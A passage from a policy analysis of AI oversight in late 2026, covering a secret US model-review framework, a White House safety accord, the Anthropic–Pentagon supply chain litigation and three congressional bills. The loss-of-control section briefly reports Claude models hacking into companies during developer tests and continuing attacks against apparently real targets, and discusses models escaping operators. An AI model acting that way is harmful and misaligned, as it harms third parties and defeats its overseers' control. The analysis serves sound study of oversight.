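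The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but refused to publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reported on 13 October that it was still secret, and there was no sign of publication by early December. Conner, who also wrote the think tank's analysis, says outsiders do not know whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. The answer matters to Britain because its institute depends on American companies for access to most of the leading models.

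The charge of licensing is strongest in Anthropic's case, where a government department used a legal power to take models off the market. OpenAI received a request, and nobody can prove what would have happened if it had refused. Section 3(c) does not settle the dispute, because it limits only what the order authorises and not older powers such as export controls. The government can therefore leave developers little choice even if the order itself is voluntary.

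The case for the order starts from the fact that Trump had already revoked President Biden's requirement that developers report on their largest models, and had promised to remove obstacles to AI companies. In Ferren and Nguyen's assessment, Nguyen argues that the government needs early access to models to judge what they can do. Nguyen also thinks companies and security officials can correct each other. Companies tend to see existential risk everywhere without knowing which dangers security officials can act on, while security officials lack the technical knowledge to tell new threats from familiar ones. An appeal to fundamental rights seems very unlikely to have persuaded this administration to seek the same access.

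That argument justifies review, but it does not justify keeping the rules secret. De Mooy accepts that a government may reasonably examine dangerous models before release, and proposes five questions that a developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer:

- Which abilities bring a model under review?
- How long can the review last, and what happens when time runs out?
- Who receives early access, and by what criteria?
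- How can a developer challenge a decision?
- What will the public learn, and when?

Almost none of these questions has a public answer. About 100 organisations had early access by August, for example, but officials had not published the criteria for choosing them. De Mooy points out that American export rules have long worked differently. Officials kept their methods of assessment classified but published the strength of encryption that required a licence, so a company could tell whether the rules applied to it.

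The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that the NSA both helps to write the test and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, check the assessments, and that a civilian standards agency publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres would probably find technical errors, but they would work with classified material, so the public would still have to take the results on trust.

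CAISI's case is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of whether secrecy increases with government access to AI models. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, writes that within days of the order the administration told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. Hickok adds that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and does not mention privacy or civil liberties, although it gives an intelligence agency early access to systems trained on huge amounts of personal data. The account of the instruction to CAISI rests on press reports, but it closely fits the prediction of securitization theory, because a civilian body that had published its findings stopped doing so after the government gained access to models.

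### Whether American oversight reaches loss of control

A model would need to hack to escape its operators, so the NSA's test may identify some of the models capable of escaping. But the test measures ability, and a model can be excellent at hacking without any tendency to act against instructions. Tendencies matter too, as in the Claude incidents, where the models kept attacking despite evidence that their targets were real.

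The order's review also comes too late. Officials see a model shortly before the developer gives it to partners, but the Claude models broke into companies during the developer's own tests. If a company kept a model for internal use, perhaps to help build its successor, the review might never begin.

Three days after signing it, Trump issued a separate memorandum on AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, the memorandum directs security agencies to make sure the systems they adopt are reliable, steerable and controllable. This covers loss of control in the government's own use of AI, but not in the laboratories where the most capable models first run.

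Officials paid more attention to the laboratories after the summer's incidents. On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them.

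A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, supervises the accord. It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force then told the companies to report incidents and rogue behaviour by their models, and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

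The task force and the companies did not agree on deadlines for the accord until 3 December. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that by the end of the year each company must set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. Reviews by company boards and standards for keeping models under control are due in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Each company also hires its own auditor, and because the accord is not binding, nobody can use it to make the company act on the auditor's findings.

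This is a fairer test of securitization theory than the June order, because the evidence on loss of control had since improved. The government responded within about two months of the first disclosures and put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge. A security frame can therefore cover a danger that has no human enemy. But the incidents looked like cyberattacks, which security officials already understood. Neither the order nor the accord's published deadlines address a gradual transfer of decisions to AI systems.

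### The Anthropic dispute

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, is the clearest evidence so far on whether courts can check security powers over AI developers. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes in detail how the dispute began.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed military uses including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The company had no technical means to enforce these limits and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. The Pentagon had not treated the limits as a security risk. It had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to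 $200 million.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon began demanding that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of its AI. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or invoke a law that compels companies to supply products essential to national security. A judge later remarked that these threats were contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated it as essential.

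Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March. Anthropic then sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws.

The California case concerned a law that Congress passed in 2010 out of concern about attacks through foreign suppliers. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. The designation also failed to meet the terms of the 2010 law.

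The government's evidence was thin, and Lin wrote that its "empty invocation of national security" did not give it unlimited authority. Its only justification was a four-page memo, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. The stated risk was that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation, but the company had shown that it could not reach or change a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The law allows a designation only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and the record did not show which ones officials had considered. The day after the formal designation, the memo's author emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a new contract, saying "we are very close here".

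The second case, in the federal appeals court in Washington, concerned a 2018 procurement law. In April the judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing how the military obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they ruled 2 to 1 for the Pentagon, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from performing security tasks, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, Associated Press, 2026).

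The two rulings conflict less than they appear to. Yang explains in *Anthropic诉特朗普政府受挫*, a Chinese news report, that the 2018 law defines a supply chain risk more broadly and does not require a bad motive. The appeals court therefore did not need to find that Anthropic was an adversary. The factual findings may also be compatible, because Anthropic cannot change a model the Pentagon already has but does decide how to train the next one.

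In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) agrees with Lin that the words "national security" cannot end judicial review. But Thayer thinks the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a company reserves control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on. Declining to renew the contract would have met that concern, and Lin confirmed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The attempt to cut Anthropic off from every agency and contractor is what needed justification.

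The industry group CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling widens what can count as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Oversight could suffer if developers keep quiet about what their models cannot safely do because they think the government will treat a usage limit as a threat.

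After the September ruling, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work, but the California ruling still protected Anthropic from the wider ban. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed as open in mid-November.

In this case judges checked a security power, and the lawsuit made the Pentagon's reasons public. But Anthropic saw the documents behind the formal designation only after it sued, whereas a state that suspends rights through derogation must announce its measures and explain them. Lin temporarily blocked the wider ban within weeks of the lawsuit, but the final ruling took more than five months, and Anthropic needed enough money to litigate in two courts at once. A smaller developer might have accepted the Pentagon's terms. When officials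 only ask a company to delay a model, as they asked OpenAI, a judge may have no formal decision to review.

The people whom Anthropic's limits might have protected had little part in the dispute, which was between a company and a government department over a contract. Americans who feared mass surveillance could rely on groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union to file supporting briefs. European law might not have helped them either, since the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security.

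### Three proposals in Congress

Three proposals in Congress would replace at least part of this informal system with law. None had passed by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that all three would create a civilian regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The oldest proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July with four other members from both parties, as *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican.

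| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| Who decides | The government can block dangerous models, but there are no binding federal safety standards | A developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model | The commerce secretary can block a model, and models must meet government standards |
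| Power over loss of control | Blocking a dangerous model | Refusing approval | Limits on how fast capabilities grow, required levels of human oversight, and tests before internal use |

Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. That would still be a large change, because Congress would have authorised the licence and a developer could argue in court that the regulator had exceeded its powers.

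SAFE AI goes furthest in addressing loss of control. It would let CAISI require companies to keep a specified level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Its evaluators would also get access to models before companies used them internally, a stage the June order does not cover. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

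The proposals differ less clearly on what must be published. The July version of FRONTIER would require independent audits and transparency reports from large developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Hashim and colleagues describe in detail the powers to test and block models under SAFE AI and MONITOR, but mention no duty to publish results. If evaluators worked inside companies and reported only to the department, the public might know little more than it does now.

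The main gain on appeals would come from ordinary American law. A company can normally ask a federal court to overturn a civilian agency's final decision if it was arbitrary or went beyond the statute, which is how Anthropic won part of its California case. This mostly helps developers whose models the regulator blocks. A member of the public who thinks the regulator approved a dangerous model would find it much harder to challenge the decision, because American courts usually require proof of a concrete personal injury, and a small risk to everyone may not be enough.

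SAFE AI would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, so a business hacked by a runaway model during a test could sue. This would give people harmed by a model a claim of their own, as a rights-based frame would, although the rest of the law relies on government control. Liability would work better for incidents like those of 2026 than for a catastrophe that killed the claimants or bankrupted the developer.

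### Gains and losses by December 2026

The first two rows concern scrutiny of developers, and the last two concern scrutiny of the public bodies that supervise them.

| Who faces scrutiny | Gains | Losses and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Developers, in Britain | The institute works more closely with defence and cyber experts, and publishes research on loss of control | It no longer works on bias, and the renaming gave it no power to demand a model |
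| Developers, in the United States | Officials can see powerful hacking models before release; six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors, and a White House task force has told them to report incidents | The June review covers only hacking, and the accord carries no penalties |
| Public bodies, in Britain | The minister promised to keep both Houses of Parliament informed | The renaming gave outsiders no new way to correct the institute |
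| Public bodies, in the United States | A court struck down the wider ban on Anthropic and exposed the weak evidence for it | The review framework is secret, the NSA applies a test it helped to write, and CAISI has reportedly stopped publishing its assessments |
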